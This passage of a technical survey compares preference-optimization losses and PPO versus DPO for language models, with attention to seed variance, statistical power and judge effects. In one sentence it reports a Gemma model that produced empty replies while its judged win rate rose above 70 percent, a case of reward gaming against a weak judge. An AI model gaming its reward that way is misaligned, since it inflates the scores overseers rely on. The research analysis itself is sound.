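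Before comparing training runs, researchers should load the same weights into both codebases and give them the same 100 preference pairs to check whether they compute the same log-probabilities, loss and first gradient. If the log-probabilities differ, the cause lies in the text processing or the forward pass and can be found without training a model. If all three agree, the optimizer is the next place to look, as it was when Huang and his coauthors compared PyTorch with TensorFlow.

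## Comparing alignment methods under one implementation

A framework's effect shows up when one method is run in two frameworks. To see how much the methods themselves differ, researchers can run many of them in one framework, with the same data and similar tuning. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski et al., ICML 2026) compares eight direct preference losses this way. Other researchers have compared DPO with its many variants, or with PPO.

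### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. They fine-tuned each model, then trained it on preference pairs with each loss in turn. In the main sweeps, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ for every loss and, with some exceptions, four learning rates. The whole study took about 651 GPU-days.

Each of these losses gives each answer a score $r$. In DPO and IPO, the score is the answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

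The losses also differ in how they use the two scores. Pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$. Pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) have one term that raises the preferred answer's score and a separate term that lowers the rejected answer's.

### ORPO with a separate fine-tuning stage

As originally designed, ORPO and ASFT use one training stage instead of two. Training starts from the base model, and the loss adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the preference term. To compare all eight methods under the same setup, Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two-stage versions of ORPO and ASFT, with supervised fine-tuning first and then training on the preference term alone.

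The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, with a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Procedure | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, both terms | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then both terms | 13.4% | 11.4% |
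| Fine-tuning, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4 percent after the same fine-tuning. ORPO in its original form scored almost 9 points lower, but with a matching procedure its score was indistinguishable from DPO's, given a standard error of about 0.8 points on each. Adding a second stage improved ORPO only when that stage also dropped the fine-tuning term.

ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$ to scale their scores either. Adding and tuning one raised ORPO by a further 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3 in the main chat experiments at 8B. On TL;DR summaries, the same change raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

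### Scores after tuning

The next table gives each method's best result. For TL;DR, GPT-4o compared summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The other columns show length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Type | TL;DR, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B | 8B, average of best three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 11.43% | 26.82% | 26.16% |
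| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 11.24% | 28.18% | 27.07% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 10.56% | 27.65% | 26.99% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 10.67% | 28.25% | 25.67% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 10.36% | 23.15% | 22.52% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 10.33% | 23.21% | 22.51% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 10.62% | 23.19% | 22.75% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 10.63% | 20.82% | 20.26% |

On TL;DR, seven methods had win rates between 90.2 and 92.6 percent. With 500 posts, a win rate near 91 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Seven equally good methods tested on separate sets of posts would typically spread over about 3.5 points, so the observed spread of 2.4 points is no evidence that they differ. ASFT scored about 4 points below the average of the others and is probably worse.

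The ranking of the four pairwise methods at 8B is equally uncertain. ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest average over its best three settings.

These results depended heavily on tuning. At 8B, DPO did best with a $\beta$ of 0.003, far below the common default of 0.1. IPO with summed log-probabilities did best with a $\beta$ of 0.001 in all three chat setups, below the range Hugging Face searched.

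### The advantage of pairwise losses

One difference between methods remained under the common pipeline. At 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, by 5.1 points on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by considering all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. If the type of loss made no difference, the actual division would have a 1 in 70 chance of producing the largest gap, which gives p = 0.014, the lowest value possible in this test. The result was the same on AlpacaEval with and without length control, ArenaHard, and MT-Bench, but these four measures are not independent because they grade the same models.

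At 3B, the scores of pairwise and pointwise methods again did not overlap on ordinary AlpacaEval or ArenaHard, but the evidence for a difference was weaker on length-controlled AlpacaEval (p = 0.057) and MT-Bench (p = 0.443). The two groups also did not overlap on the three measures reported for Mistral 7B, matching the Llama 8B results. On math problems, their scores overlapped for the 7B Qwen model but not for the 14B model, where pairwise methods averaged 31.5 to 32.8 percent and pointwise methods averaged 30.8 to 31.0 percent.

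A cleaner test kept the score the same and changed only whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. With the score from AlphaPO, the 14B model reached 31.6 percent with the pairwise loss and 29.2 percent with the pointwise loss. With the score from f-DPO, another DPO variant, it reached 28.4 percent with the pairwise loss and 27.5 percent with the pointwise loss. At 7B, the two losses differed by 0.3 points or less with either score.

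Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the 8B result. Picking the best of many runs favors methods with more runs, and the pointwise methods had more. NCA had 36 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, while SimPO had 7 because the researchers fixed its learning rate. DPO and IPO were tested at only three learning rates. The range of learning rates may have mattered more than the number of runs. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tested, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, so a wider range could have improved methods of both types.

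### Why the type of loss might matter

The explanation that Gorbatovski and colleagues propose concerns the average score of all the answers to a prompt. Suppose the preferred answer has a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 1. Subtracting 0.1 from both leaves the difference at 2, so a pairwise loss does not change. ASFT's pointwise loss, with $\beta = 1$, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l).$$

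The pointwise loss has a slope of −0.05 with respect to the preferred score and 0.73 with respect to the rejected score. Lowering both scores by 0.1 therefore reduces the loss by about 0.07, although their ranking and the gap between them stay the same. Pointwise losses therefore also train the model to adjust each prompt's average score, which may use capacity it needs to rank difficult pairs.

If this explanation is right, the two types of loss should perform alike on very easy tasks, where the model has capacity for both jobs, and on very hard ones, where it can do little of either. The gap should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty. To test this, the researchers trained tiny networks on 2,000 artificial pairs, with 1,000 random seeds. When all prompts had the same average score, the two types were equally accurate. When half the prompts had a higher average, pairwise losses did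 better in a network with three hidden units. The difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four.

The tiny networks show that the mechanism can work, and the Llama 8B results fit the prediction that pairwise training leaves more of these prompt-level differences. But the researchers decided which real tasks counted as easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to predict, before training, where the gap will appear.

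Gorbatovski and colleagues matched the training stages across published methods, searched over each method's settings, and measured how much of the difference between the methods remained. They used DeepSpeed and FlashAttention 2 throughout and did not vary number formats, kernels or sharding, so the study does not measure infrastructure effects.

### Twenty variants of DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used another shared codebase to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 preference losses, using five seeds for each, and tested it on 1,319 grade-school math problems. None of the other 19 losses significantly beat DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. Li draws the broader conclusion that the choice of loss is worth only about 1 point.

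The experiment cannot support a figure that small. Its significance threshold was 0.05 divided by 19, to account for the number of comparisons. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. With that much variation and five seeds per method, a loss function would have to beat DPO by about 8 points to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points and did not reach it.

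The seeding was also faulty because Li's code never passed the seed to PyTorch's data shuffler, so runs with different seeds saw the examples in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Li found the bug and retrained five methods at this size with three working seeds. DPO then scored 49.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.61, and IPO scored 52.2 with 0.22. The 3.2-point gap is more than eight times its standard error, so at least one variant probably did beat DPO in this setup.

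Li also used published default settings instead of tuning each loss. SimPO multiplies the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token by $\beta$, then subtracts a fixed margin, here 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer's average would have to be 5 higher to reach the margin, which is a very large difference. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' math experiments, which also used Qwen 2.5 models, SimPO did best with $\beta = 20$. Its poor result in Li's test may be due more to the default settings than to the loss.

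### PPO against DPO

Disputes over PPO and DPO are harder to settle because PPO's results also depend on newly written answers and a reward model.

In 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, although companies had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that researchers had been running PPO badly. They found that PPO improved when they normalized the advantages, used large batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task they tried. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that additions to the code produced most of PPO's lead over TRPO. However, only advantage normalization is specific to reinforcement learning, so DPO can also use large batches or a moving reference model.

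Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument against DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though the third answer doesn't appear in the preference data. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never writes the third answer. The example shows that DPO's loss permits such a policy, but not how often training produces one.

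In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the preference data and the reward model. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with DPO and with PPO on each of five datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five, with a lead of 0.1 to 1.2 points on each and 0.7 overall. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. If the algorithms were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons by chance 1 time in 16.

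Other choices mattered more. With DPO alone, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference dataset. Replacing PPO's 13B reward model with a 70B one raised the average by only 0.6 points but raised accuracy on grade-school math from 53 to 58 percent.

Li's 2026 comparison partially retests online against offline training. At 1.5B parameters, a version of GRPO, the online method, scored 58.0 percent on grade-school math, 8.9 points more than DPO, the offline method, with working seeds. On a harder math benchmark, they scored 26.6 and 26.5. GRPO kept generating new solutions during training, while DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so the 8.9-point gap reflects a difference in data as well as in the algorithm.

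### When RLHF and DPO should differ

Theory suggests that some of these disagreements are real. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) found that, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, which method should perform better depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy can represent the best possible behavior.

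| | Reward model is adequate | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is adequate | both reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy is too limited | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

If the policy is limited but the reward model is adequate, RLHF can find the best behavior the policy is capable of. DPO fits the policy directly to the preferences and may produce worse behavior. If the reward model is the weak part, RLHF loses information that DPO would have kept.

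With limited data, Shi and colleagues expect reward modeling to need fewer comparisons than DPO. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a DPO policy has to set the probability of every token, which requires predicting how good the possible continuations will be. For a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, they show that a reward model's error can fall in proportion to $k \log d / n$ with $n$ comparisons, whereas DPO's error falls no faster than $d/n$. With 4,096 features, of which 5 percent matter, $k \log d / n$ is about 2.4 times smaller than $d/n$, ignoring unknown constants. This ratio can't be used to predict the difference in real models, because the proof covers only two-token answers and an estimator that exploits the small number of relevant features.

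Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large with three seeds. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. They apply the same reasoning to earlier disputes, noting that Xu and Ivison had good reward signals, while the original DPO paper compared DPO with PPO using a weak reward model. Huang and colleagues' TL;DR rebuild is also consistent with this, since its reward models ranked unseen pairs better than DPO did at every size.

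This explanation is plausible, but a reward model may be judged strong only because PPO won. Both explanations could also be true, because PPO may have needed a good reward model as well as the additions that Xu and colleagues identified.

### Variation between seeds, test sets and judges

To be meaningful, a difference between methods, like one between frameworks, has to exceed the variation between repeated runs. Retraining with a new seed changes the order of the data and sometimes the initial weights. Retesting the same trained model can also change its score if it samples its answers. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation of DPO models' math scores across five sampling seeds ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 points, depending on the benchmark. These figures exclude variation from training.

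Results can vary widely when only the training seed changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and tried for weeks to improve its accuracy with new data. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. This was supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may vary less. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, but the variation differed about sixfold between models and training procedures.

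The choice of test prompts also adds error. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO study, reports typical standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its evaluations. Using more prompts reduces this error but does not correct a judge's consistent bias toward wrong answers.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the judge. It compares two ways of choosing training pairs for online DPO, either at random or by a method meant to find the most informative ones. For a small Qwen model trained to be harmless, with the Skywork reward model as the judge, random selection had a win rate of 60.9 percent and the other method 61.5. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the rates were 85.1 and 66.4. The judge also labeled the training pairs, so these figures combine its effects on training and grading and do not directly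 measure judge error.

Standard deviations over three seeds ranged from 1 to 5 points with those two judges, but reached 39 points with a weaker judge because some runs collapsed. In one run with a third judge, a Gemma model eventually gave an empty reply to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate rose above 70 percent.

### Detecting a two-point gap with three seeds

Suppose two methods differ by 2 points and a researcher trains each with three seeds. If the runs of each method have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

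$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s.$$

With six runs, a difference has to be at least 2.78 standard errors from zero, or about $2.3s$, to be significant at the 5 percent level. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about $3.1s$. The table applies these multiples to standard deviations from the studies above.

| Example | Standard deviation | Smallest significant gap | Gap with an 80% chance of detection | Seeds per method to detect 2 points |
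|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on math, Li | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| KTO or SimPO on math, Li | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Online DPO win rate, Skywork judge | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Fine-tuning for Greek | 4.4 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 77 |

Three seeds are enough only in the first case. Even then, the researcher would need to know the standard deviation in advance, because with three runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

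Using the same seeds for both methods can make the comparison more precise, since each pair of runs shares some random choices. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method, VEPO, on six math benchmarks. At 1.5B, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. The average lead is 2.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.6. Treating the six runs as unrelated would widen the interval to roughly 1.0 to 3.4.

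Estimates from three shared seeds can also be less precise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method, GAPO, beat SimPO on a 7B Mistral model by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points. The interval runs from 1.4 to 4.7 points, so GAPO was probably better, but by an uncertain amount. The paper separately lists the seed used to develop the method, so the comparison excludes a run that may have influenced the method's design.

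Running more seeds cannot reveal a mistake in the code. If a library computes one method's loss incorrectly, or a default setting suits one method badly, that method has the same disadvantage with every seed. The result can then be highly statistically significant and still provide little evidence about the method.

### Infrastructure effects on the same tasks

We can compare a gap between methods with an infrastructure effect only when both were measured on similar tasks with similar metrics. None of the tests of precision, kernels, sharding or export described earlier used length-controlled AlpacaEval, so we can't say whether such choices could outweigh the 5.1-point advantage of pairwise losses at 8B.

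Results on grade-school math allow a direct comparison between the effect of the alignment method and the effect of one part of the infrastructure, the code that grades answers. Li reports that SimPO, the worst preference loss at smaller sizes, became the best method at 7B, scoring 85.8 percent compared with 83.9 for DPO and 76.4 for supervised fine-tuning. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the required format. More lenient grading lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises the fine-tuned model's by 3.9, which cuts SimPO's lead over fine-tuning from 9.4 points to about 0.6. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the seed bug, so the 7B ranking is also based on what were effectively single runs.

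Zhang and colleagues' sharding experiment also used grade-school math, but its test set was too small to show whether sharding's effect was larger or smaller than a 2-point difference between methods.

Chat templates may affect scores much more than the choice of alignment method, although the comparison is rough. Among the eight tuned methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared, the best and worst averages for the 7B Qwen model on math benchmarks were 1.8 points apart. Liu and colleagues tested an untrained 7B math model on a similar set of benchmarks and found that removing the Qwen template raised its average by 11.7 points. The models were different, and training with a template would probably reduce its effect. Still, two papers that tested Qwen models with different templates could easily report a gap several times larger than the one between the best and worst of these methods.
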